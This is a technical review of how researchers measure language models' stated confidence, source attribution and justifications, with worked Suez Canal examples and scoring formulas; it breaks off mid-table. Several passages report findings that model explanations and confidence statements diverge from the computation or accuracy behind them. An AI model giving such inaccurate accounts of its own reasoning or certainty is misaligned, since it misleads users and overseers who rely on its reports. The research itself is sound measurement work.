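# Measuring stated confidence, source attribution and justification standards in language models

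## What does it mean to measure a model's confidence, sources and standards?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text in response to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and many people use them to look things up. A person who cannot check an answer may ask the model how sure it is, where the information comes from, and why anyone should believe it. Models reply fluently to all these questions, and researchers in computer science and psychology have built methods for testing how reliable the replies are.

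Suppose someone asks a model what year the Suez Canal opened, and also asks for its confidence, a source and a reason. The model replies that the canal opened in 1869, that it is 90% sure, and that the date comes from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. As its reason, it states that Empress Eugénie of France attended the opening ceremony in November of that year. Anyone can look up the date, which is correct, but the rest of the reply is harder to check because it concerns the model's answer rather than the canal.

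Each addition illustrates a different thing to measure. The 90% is a stated confidence, which is a probability or degree of certainty that a model expresses in numbers or words. Naming the encyclopaedia is source attribution. The remark about the empress is a justification, and it depends on the model's justification standard, which is the kind and amount of evidence the model requires before it asserts, accepts or defends a claim. Measuring this standard takes more than one reply. If a model gives the date when an encyclopaedia supports it but declines when the only support is an anonymous forum post, it applies a stricter standard than a model that answers in both cases.

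### How a model produces its reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. If the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), the same question should produce the same reply each time. If it draws at random according to the probabilities (sampling), the model may answer the same question with 1869 nine times and 1867 the tenth.

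The probabilities come from training. A model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, whether or not the continuation answers a question. Instruction tuning then trains it further on requests and suitable replies. This second stage affects what can be measured. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked small models from the Qwen2.5 family to choose among five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". The one base model chose almost only the two extreme labels, and the researchers had to leave its stated confidence out of their comparison.

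Many products also run a search and put the documents they find in the prompt, the text that the model continues. A date in the reply may then come from one of these documents or from the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The reply may be worded the same way in either case.

The model generates the percentage, the name of the encyclopaedia and the reason in the same loop as the date. It writes "90%" because those tokens are a likely continuation. No separate component looks up the probability that the model gave to "1869" and copies it into the sentence, but researchers with access to the token probabilities can look it up. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call this implicit confidence, as opposed to the explicit confidence stated in the text. For a multiple-choice question, researchers read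 the probability of each answer letter. For an open question, they ask the model whether its own answer is true and read the probability of "true".

The 90% could still be informative, since a model that writes one token at a time can also compute further ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments in which Claude 3.5 Haiku settled on a rhyme word before it began the line that would end with it. A model might likewise compute something about the reliability of its answer and express it in the percentage, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

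### Statement, behaviour and internal state

Experiments can draw on three kinds of evidence. The first is the statement, meaning the text itself. The second is behaviour, meaning what the model outputs when someone changes the input by repeating the question, removing a document, adding a fact or stating a penalty for errors. The third is the model's internal states, or activations, which are long lists of numbers it computes at each layer to predict the next token. To study activations, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether the answer will be right, from the activations alone.

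A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. When Claude is asked how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, it describes the standard school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic traced the computation and found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that determines the last digit. The answer is correct and the school method is valid, but Claude did not use that method to get the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic without such help.

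Examining a model's internals also has limits. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and a probe may pick up something trivial. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, then trained a second classifier on only the words of the question. In nine of eleven tests on factual recall, the probe did no better than this classifier at the earliest layer where the probe worked. Its success at that layer may come more from the question than from anything the model had computed.

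### What would make a stated confidence correct

A model that states 90% confidence in an answer may still be right or wrong, so testing its confidence requires many answers. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In Steyvers and Peters's example, a model that reports 75% confidence on a set of questions should get 75% of them right. If its average confidence is higher than its share of right answers, the model is overconfident.

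Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. For example, a model that gets half its questions right and attaches 50% confidence to every answer has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Its user knows how often it errs but not which answers to check.

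A model's confidence can also be measured from its behaviour, and the result may not match the confidence it states. Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and recorded how closely the answers agreed in meaning. Stated confidence had almost no correlation with this agreement or with the probes (0.086, where 1 would mean the same ranking). They also offered the models a bet that gave one point for a right answer, took away two for a wrong one, and gave nothing for passing. Someone with a 90% chance of being right gains 0.7 points on average by answering. Yet when the models had stated a confidence of 90 or more, they passed 26.8% of the time. Either the stated confidence or the choice to pass did not match the model's chance of being right, or the points did not affect the choice as they should have. The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters, which is small by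 current standards, so the figures may not apply to commercial systems.

A model's activations are a separate source of evidence about its confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model could predict both its accuracy and its stated confidence, but from nearly unrelated directions in the activations. The activations in that study therefore contained information about accuracy that the stated percentage did not reflect. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a closer connection, in which stated confidence and token-based confidence are both imperfect measures of one internal signal that drives the decision to abstain. However, that signal only weakly predicted correctness, ranking a right answer above a wrong one 59% of the time, where chance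 gives 50%.

So a percentage could match an internal signal and still mislead. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "faithful calibration" for agreement between expressed and internal uncertainty, as opposed to agreement with accuracy. A model whose internal state strongly favours 1867 and that says it is 99% sure of 1867 is faithful in this sense but wrong about the canal. A reader deciding whether to rely on the date needs the stated confidence to match accuracy.

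### Two ways for a source to be correct

"The date comes from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*" can mean that the encyclopaedia gives the date, or that the model would not have given the date without the encyclopaedia. The first meaning is about support, and a reader can check it by opening the encyclopaedia. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this corroborative attribution and observes that it does not depend on the model, since the same sources would support the same sentence if another model wrote it.

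The second reading concerns influence, or contributive attribution, which can be established only by changing the input. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) put a piece of information in the prompt, record the answer, then remove the information and ask again several times. If the model answers 1869 with the encyclopaedia passage present and rarely without it, the passage was influential. If the model still answers 1869 without the passage, the passage was not influential, however well it supports the date. The model's own statement of which supplied information its answer depended on is a self-attribution, and the removal test shows whether that statement is correct.

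A passage can also influence what a model writes without supporting it, for example when the model misreads the passage. *ContextCite* (2024) points out that a search for supporting sources could then find nothing, while a search for causes would find the misread passage.

The removal test works only on what is in the prompt. If the model met the encyclopaedia only during training, the direct equivalent would be to train it again without the encyclopaedia, which is rarely practical. Zhou and colleagues also note that they measure dependence, not internal reliance. If a passage reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, the test will count the passage as non-influential. To find out whether the model still drew on it, researchers would have to examine the model's internal states.

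### Reasons and the evidence behind them

The empress did attend the opening in 1869, and her visit is a respectable reason for the date, but that doesn't mean the model relied on it. Here, a stated justification is correct if it names the evidence that the answer actually relied on. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes whether an explanation captures the model's own behaviour from whether it appeals to evidence that people would consider relevant. An explanation that appeals to such evidence can be thoroughly convincing even if it doesn't capture the model's behaviour.

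Some reasons imply a test of their own. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave models a question about films with short profiles of the candidates, and asked which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* on the ground that its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to that film. An unrelated sentence of similar length left the choice as it was. (The added sentence was untrue of the film, which does not matter, since the model had complained only of a missing fact.)

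In this case the stated reason had some influence on the choice. Results across the whole experiment were mixed. With one group of three models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did, but with a second group the difference was not significant. The strongest effect came from where a sentence was placed, regardless of its content. An irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than to the profile of a candidate the model had never mentioned.

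To measure a model's standard of justification rather than its reasons for a single claim, a researcher would vary the evidence across many questions and record what evidence leads the model to assert a claim or give it up. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) takes up a related requirement from the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, who hold that one verbal report is not enough to attribute a belief to a model. The supposed belief should also be accurate, cohere with the model's other beliefs, stay uniform across settings and show in the model's behavior.

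### Where the grouping comes from

The grouping of confidence, sources and justification comes from educational psychology. In 1997 Barbara Hofer and Paul Pintrich reviewed the research on epistemic beliefs, which are beliefs about what knowledge is and how people come to know things, and divided them into four dimensions. Certainty is about whether knowledge is fixed or open to revision. Structure, which they called simplicity, is about whether knowledge consists of isolated facts or connected ideas. Source is about whether it comes from authorities or from one's own thinking, and justification is about how one decides that a claim deserves belief. *Justification for knowing in a digitalised landscape* notes that recent research divides justification further, into justification by authority, by multiple sources and by personal judgement. An answer that points to an encyclopaedia would fall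 under authority.

Certainty, source and justification have counterparts in the Suez reply. Structure is a view of knowledge as a whole, so nothing that accompanies a single answer corresponds to it. Even the three counterparts are loose matches, because a student's belief about certainty concerns knowledge in general, while the model's 90% concerns one date. But the student's beliefs and the parts of the reply both bear on how far to trust a claim, where it comes from and on what grounds to accept it.

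Measuring a model's confidence, sources and standards doesn't presuppose that it has a human psychology. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that language models form beliefs or weigh evidence at all, and treats their outputs as continuations of text. Steyvers and Peters don't go that far. They point to similarities between people and models in overconfidence and in how well confidence tracks accuracy, though they doubt that models evaluate their own processing unless a prompt makes them do so. The measurements don't depend on which view is right, since the share of correct answers among those given at 90% stated confidence, for example, is the same either way.

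The psychology matters for the choice of instrument. Researchers commonly study epistemic beliefs through self-report, in which people answer questions about themselves, for example by rating their agreement with items on a questionnaire. A model's statement "I am 90% sure" has the same form. Whether such an answer is good evidence depends on construct validity, which is whether the instrument measures what its users say it measures. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by asking for confidence once as a number from 0 to 100 and once as one of the five labels. Two good measures of one property should rank the answers in much the same order, but the correlation was 0.126, below the minimum of 0.60 that the researchers had set before the experiment.

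## How do you get a model to state its confidence?

The confidence figure a model gives depends heavily on how researchers ask for it. They call this procedure elicitation, and it includes the wording of the prompt, the scale, the answer format and the number of replies they collect. Most research uses one of six methods, or a mixture of them. Only some of these methods have the model state its confidence, while the others infer it from token probabilities or repeated answers.

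### Probability of the answer tokens

Before 2022, most researchers measured a model's confidence from token probabilities, such as those of the answer letters in a multiple-choice question. The researcher lists the options and ends the prompt just before the answer, so that the next token is a letter. This takes no more computation than getting the answer. However, it requires access to the token probabilities, which many companies don't provide for their models.

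Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried this on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided that the format let them see the options before choosing one. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model avoided that option.

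Reading confidence from token probabilities works badly on open-ended questions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that these probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about the claim. A model that strongly favours George Washington as the answer may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", so that neither gets a high probability.

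Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is used to train chat models, rewards replies that people prefer and tends to concentrate probability on them. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the token probabilities, largely corrected this on three tests.

### Probability of "true"

To handle open-ended questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model judge its own answer. After the model answers, a second prompt repeats the question, shows the answer as a "proposed answer", and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The probability the model gives to "(A)" is its confidence, called P(True). Because the verdict is a single token, the number of ways to phrase the answer doesn't matter. The method needs token probabilities and a second run of the model.

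Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50% for typical answers. Twenty examples improved it considerably. Showing the model five sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer programs.

Models were worse at judging their own answers than options written by people. One explanation Kadavath and colleagues offer is that models are overconfident about their own output. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports this by showing that confidence can depend on whether the prompt presents an answer as the user's or the model's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model.

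### A number in the reply

Lin and colleagues were the first to train a model to state a calibrated confidence in its own answers. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, each followed by GPT-3's answer and a confidence equal to its accuracy on that type of question. Even a correct answer such as "10 × 10 = 100" could therefore be labelled with low confidence, because GPT-3 usually failed at two-digit multiplication. The trained model was still moderately calibrated on types of arithmetic not included in these questions.

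In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2 for an answer and a probability, without extra training. This method takes a few extra tokens and works on any model that produces text. They also asked for several guesses, each with its own probability. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's calibration error (a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.234 with one guess and 0.065 with four.

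Models typically fail by giving a high number nearly every time. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave seven small models 524 trivia questions with a minimal prompt, which told them to answer and then "state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100". On average, 91.7% of the usable replies gave a confidence of 95 or more. The lowest share for any model was 72.4%, and two models never gave a confidence below 50. Cacioli argues that this is worse than ordinary miscalibration, because a researcher can rescale numbers that are too high but cannot recover differences that the model never reported.

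These results come from small models and a bare prompt, but other studies also find mostly high numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies per question from three small open models that reason before answering. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and even the wrong answers clustered near the top of the scale. Among larger models, Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 in 68.4% of its replies and was right in 79% of those. Larger models' stated confidence is still useful, because right answers tended to get higher confidence than wrong ones in all six main models that Dai and Wang tested.

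Tian and colleagues concluded that the confidence large chat models state is often better calibrated than their probabilities. For small models, the probabilities can be the better signal, at least for telling right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared two signals from the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model's stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability across possible first tokens did so 70% of the time.

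### A probability for every option

If a model's output gives only 60% confidence in one option, we can't tell whether the other 40% belongs mostly to one alternative or is spread evenly across the rest. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore asked models for the probability of every option in multiple-choice questions. They counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer and gave partial credit for ties. The method needs only text, but the reply gets longer with each option. It also needs a fixed list of options, so it doesn't suit open questions.

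The probabilities may not add up to 100%, in which case Michael and colleagues divide each one by the total. This makes the figures usable but can hide a contradiction. A model that gives 90% to each of two incompatible answers ends up at 50% for each, the same as a model that gave 50% to both. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* instead compares the total confidence across four options with the 100% it should equal.

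### Agreement among repeated samples

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and count how often the most common answer appears. This needs only the model's text output, but ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one. Open questions also require deciding whether differently worded answers mean the same thing, and Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for this.

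*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that methods using several samples, for example five, consistently worked better than a single stated confidence number. It recommends asking for several guesses with probabilities, repeating the question, and combining the answers with the stated probabilities. This worked better than counting answers alone.

Tian and colleagues seem to report the opposite. They couldn't see the commercial models' token probabilities, so they estimated them from ten samples, which amounts to measuring agreement. The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than these estimates. But for ChatGPT, the two methods were about equally good at identifying which answers to trust on two of the three question sets. Agreement may be a good guide to which answers are safer without being a good estimate of the chance that they are right.

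Sampling can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. When Cacioli drew ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions, all ten were wrong for 36.5% of the questions. If the ten wrong answers are the same, sampling assigns complete confidence to a false answer.

### Words such as "probably"

People usually express doubt in words, and models can too. A word or phrase that signals certainty or uncertainty is called an epistemic marker. A researcher can get one from a single reply, but still has to turn it into a number.

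Tian and colleagues gave models a list of phrases running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance" and converted each phrase to a probability in two ways. One used a survey in which 123 people gave the probability that each phrase suggested to them. The other used how often the model's answers were right when it chose that phrase on a separate set of questions. For ChatGPT on science questions, the calibration error was 0.166 using the survey and 0.064 using the model's accuracy.

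Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, let the model choose its own phrases, or markers, to express confidence. They define a marker's value as the accuracy of the answers that contain it, so "fairly certain" has a value of 80% if 80% of those answers are right. In most of their analyses they drop markers that occur fewer than ten times, because accuracy estimated from so few answers is unreliable. The method requires questions with known answers, and a value learned on one set of questions may not hold on another.

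### One question, six results

Suppose a model gets the question "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" with the options (A) 1859, (B) 1867, (C) 1869 and (D) 1882. The figures in the table are invented.

| Method | What the researcher collects | Confidence in 1869 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens | A 0.04, B 0.17, C 0.78, D 0.01 | 78% |
| Probability of "true" | Shown 1869 as the proposed answer: True 0.62, False 0.38 | 62% |
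| Stated number | "C, 95%" | 95% |
| Every option | A 10%, B 30%, C 80%, D 5%, which add up to 125% | 80 ÷ 125 = 64% |
| Repeated samples | C nine times, B once | 90% |
| Epistemic marker | "I'm fairly certain it's C"; earlier answers with this phrase were right 71% of the time | 71% |

The most likely answer is 1869 under every method, but the confidence ranges from 62% to 95%. A company that showed users only answers with at least 80% confidence would show this one if it used the stated number or repeated samples, and withhold it if it used any other method.

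Some of the disagreement could be luck. If the model replies directly with a letter and has a 78% chance of choosing C, ten samples will contain nine or more Cs about one time in three. The methods also disagree because they measure different things. For the letter probabilities, the model compares 1869 with three other years, while for P(True) it judges 1869 on its own. Every answer with the phrase "fairly certain" would receive the same 71%. The 95% may be the number that this model usually gives. To find out which method best matches the model's accuracy, a researcher would have to run all six on many questions.

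### Before the answer or after it

You can ask a model for its confidence before it answers, along with the answer, or in a later message. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before reasoning is the chance that the model will solve the problem, while confidence stated afterwards is the chance that this particular answer is right. A model that solves 60% of problems of a certain type should state 60% beforehand, but it might reasonably state 20% after a solution with a doubtful step.

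Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models for their confidence before and after answering. In nearly all settings, confidence stated after the answer was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Most of the gains were modest. The largest were in mathematics, where working through a problem presumably reveals more about its difficulty.

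Asking for confidence beforehand is still useful when answering takes a lot of compute, since questions with low stated confidence can be sent to a better model. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. Their training data came from 30 sampled answers to each trivia question. The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often badly calibrated on other tasks.

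Asking for the answer and the confidence together can also improve calibration. When Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT for one guess, its confidence was better calibrated on all three question sets if it gave both in one message than if they asked for the confidence in a second message.

### Scale, format and rounding

Models use few of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100. In the tests by Dai and Wang, each of the six main models used between 15 and 28 values, and the three it used most made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Rounding was also common when Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and give the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. All of GPT-4o's probabilities were round numbers, compared with 18% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. When a model rounds heavily, a difference between 90 and 95 may mean little.

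Dai and Wang then compared scales, and every model they tested gave better results on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. Their measure runs from 0, where confidence carries no information about correctness, to 1, where it captures all the information available from the task. With the shorter scale, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, which counts confidence as high only above 90% or 95% of the scale. Only one or two values on the 0 to 20 scale are that high.

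Unusual scales gave worse results. With a range of 60 to 100, the models gave numbers close to the top, and GPT-5.2 fell to 0.69. With a range of 3 to 38, up to 21% of one model's replies were clearly outside the range.

Asking for confidence in words instead of numbers can even reduce accuracy. Cacioli also gave the seven small models a prompt with ten confidence categories. Five of them answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, compared with 59–76% with the numerical prompt. The category prompt referred to "the answer above", although the model had not yet given one, and it forbade explanation. Cacioli warns that this particular wording, rather than the use of categories, may have caused the drop.

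A model that does well in one format may do badly in another. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) ranked 20 models twice by how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. One ranking used the models' decisions to keep or withdraw each answer, and the other used stated numbers from 0 to 100. The correlation between the rankings was zero. The questions also differed, so the result can't show how much of the mismatch is due to format.

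### Reasoning, temperature and examples

Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that having models write out their reasoning before answering did not improve their stated confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, a later model with much more training in reasoning. The average squared difference between its confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. Some reasoning appears to help, but the difference between standard and high effort is no larger than the variation between runs.

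A temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding, which makes experiments easy to repeat but leaves no variation for the sampling method to measure. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used a temperature of 1, ran every question three times and reported the variation. A higher temperature doesn't get rid of round numbers. In one of Dai and Wang's tests, 88% of GPT-5.2's replies at a temperature of 1 were still multiples of five.

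Examples in the prompt show the model what range of confidence to use. Lin and colleagues found that putting 50 examples in the prompt made GPT-3 almost as well calibrated as training it on 10,000. But examples and instructions can also suggest particular values. The *Confidence Bench* prompt explains that 25 means a random guess among four options, and almost all the numbers Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave were near 25 or between 80 and 100. The prompt is probably part of the reason for the cluster near 25.

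### When the model refuses to answer

Some replies contain no usable answer or confidence, and leaving them out can distort the results. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models and model settings 200 multiple-choice questions with four options, and scored every refusal or unreadable reply as a randomly chosen answer with 25% confidence. They argue that leaving refusals out would make models look better than they are if they refuse mostly when questions are hard. For example, a model that answers 50 easy questions correctly at 95% confidence and refuses 50 hard ones would look almost perfect without the refusals, even though its confidence on the hard questions was never measured.

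The rule has its own drawback, because it treats a refusal as a statement that the model is guessing, and a refusal doesn't always express uncertainty. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, 18.7% of the time. Across all models, most refusals came on questions about the exact words of well-known books, and most of those refusals concerned copyright.

The rule is also fairly generous to refusals. A random answer at 25% confidence has an expected squared error of 0.1875, and five of the 15 did worse than that, so they could have expected a better score by refusing every question. Publishing the refusal rate next to the score, as *Confidence Bench* does, lets readers see how much of a result depends on the rule.

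In Cacioli's study, replies were unreadable more often when the model had the right answer (18.8%) than when it had a wrong one (10.1%), so dropping them removed a disproportionate number of correct answers.

### Confidence in long answers

These methods work best when an answer is right or wrong as a whole. If someone asks for a page on the history of the Suez Canal, the reply may contain ten claims, eight of them true, and it is unclear what "90% sure" would mean. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true, nine of the ten will be true on average, but the chance that all ten are true is only 35%, assuming the claims are independent.

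A researcher can avoid this ambiguity by splitting the reply into separate claims and asking the model for its confidence in each. The result depends on how the reply is split. "The canal opened in 1869 after ten years of construction" makes one claim about a date and another about a duration, and someone has to decide whether to count them separately. Errors also tend to come in groups, because the claims depend on each other. If the canal opened in a different year, the duration may be wrong too.

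Asking the model for a number or for P(True) is easy to adapt, since the researcher can show it one claim at a time, but it takes another prompt for each claim. Token probabilities are harder to use because a claim extends over many tokens and, as Lin and colleagues note, a complex claim has a vast number of paraphrases. With repeated samples, the researcher would generate several pages and check how many contain the claim. A page that leaves it out doesn't necessarily contradict it, so the researcher would need to count omissions and contradictions separately.

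It can be unclear how much of a sentence an epistemic marker covers. In "The canal probably opened in 1869, after ten years of construction", "probably" may or may not apply to the ten years. Liu, Zong and colleagues study only brief answers and acknowledge that markers alone can't measure confidence in long texts.

Kadavath and colleagues used P(True) on long answers, but they gave each answer a single probability. Their long answers were computer programs and solutions to maths problems, which can be judged as a whole by whether the program works or the final result is right. A page of history has no such overall test, so each claim needs its own check and its own confidence.

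## How is stated confidence scored?

To score a model's stated confidence, a researcher needs to know how confident the model said it was in each answer and whether that answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that most benchmarks already supply both. Yet none of the nine recent model reports they reviewed gave a calibration score.

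Several scores are in common use, and they can rank the same two models differently. Suppose models A and B each answer ten questions and get six right. Their confidence is written here as a number from 0 to 1.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 6 | 4 |
| A | 0.6 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |

### Overconfidence and calibration error

The simplest score is overconfidence:

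overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

A's mean confidence is (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.6) ÷ 10 = 0.78. Its accuracy is 0.6, so its overconfidence is 0.18. B's overconfidence is 0.

When a score compares only mean confidence with accuracy, errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model states 0.5 for six answers, all of them right, and 1.0 for twelve others, eight of them right. Its mean confidence is 0.83 and its accuracy is 0.78. These are close, even though its confidence was 0.5 too low on the first group and 0.33 too high on the second.

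Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents most of this cancelling. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

A is right on 67% of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence, a gap of 0.233, and on 50% of those it gives with 0.6 confidence, a gap of 0.1. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.18. This equals its overconfidence because A is overconfident in both groups. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence.

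B's ECE is 0, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers. Wang and colleagues note that attaching a model's overall accuracy to every answer always gives this result. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a degenerate case and adds a second score that measures discrimination.

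### Choosing the bins

Ten bins of equal width are common, but a different choice can change the result a lot. Suppose A had got all four of its 0.6 answers right and only two of its six 0.9 answers. It would still have six right answers and an overconfidence of 0.18. With 0.6 and 0.9 in separate bins, its ECE would be 0.6 × 0.567 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.50. With two bins split at 0.5, all ten answers would share a bin and the ECE would be 0.18.

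Choosing bins is harder for stated confidence because so many of the numbers are near the top of the scale. Michael and colleagues add an eleventh bin for a confidence of exactly 1, which separates claims of certainty from claims of 0.9 or 0.95. Another option is to put the same number of answers in each bin. In experiments based on image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this consistently gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. But if a model states 1.0 for two thirds of its answers, all of those answers fall in the same bin, so the bins can't hold equal numbers.

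Smoothed ECE estimates accuracy at each confidence level without using bins. At a confidence of 0.8, it gives the most weight to answers with confidence close to 0.8, so answers at 0.79 and 0.81 count almost equally. Smoothed and binned ECE can give noticeably different scores. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, ffrench-Constant and colleagues report 0.086 with ten bins and 0.115 with smoothing.

*V-ECE* (2026) fits a function that corrects the model's confidence. When error is measured as an absolute gap, the estimate of that error is unbiased as long as the function always corrects in the right direction, even if the size of the correction is wrong.

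### The Brier score and honest reporting

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer at 0.9 scores 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.81. A's ten answers add up to 4 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.70, so its Brier score is 0.27. B's add up to 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40, so its Brier score is 0.24.

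The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster can't improve her expected score by reporting something other than her true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report makes her expected score worse. To see why the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the forecaster states *p*. Her expected loss is

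q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on what she states. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so she does best by stating q. If q is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.33 for stating 0.9.

The difference has to be squared. If the loss were the plain distance between *p* and *y*, the expected loss at *q* = 0.6 would be 0.6 × (1 − *p*) + 0.4 × *p* = 0.6 − 0.2*p*. This is lowest at *p* = 1, so a forecaster who thought an answer 60% likely would do best by claiming certainty.

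Expected calibration error (ECE) isn't strictly proper, because over many answers, stating the overall accuracy every time scores as well as stating the true chance for each answer. The logarithmic score is strictly proper. Its loss is −ln(p) for a right answer stated with confidence p and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. It is awkward for models that often state 100%, because a single wrong answer at that confidence makes the loss infinite.

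A scoring rule can give a person a reason to report their confidence honestly, but it affects a model's percentages only if someone uses it in training or describes it in the prompt. Otherwise, it only scores them.

### What the Brier score combines

B has the better Brier score, although A's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones slightly and B's doesn't separate them at all. A formula that Murphy published in 1973 explains why. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives it as

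Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Let *w* be the share of answers at a given confidence *p*, let *q* be their accuracy, and let *ȳ* be the accuracy over all answers. Then:

- uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ)
- reliability = Σ w(p − q)²
- resolution = Σ w(q − ȳ)²

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the formula that splits the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty from the same algebra that shows the score is proper. For a group of answers with stated confidence p, of which a fraction q are correct, the average loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaged over the groups, the first term is reliability and the second is uncertainty minus resolution.

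| Model | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
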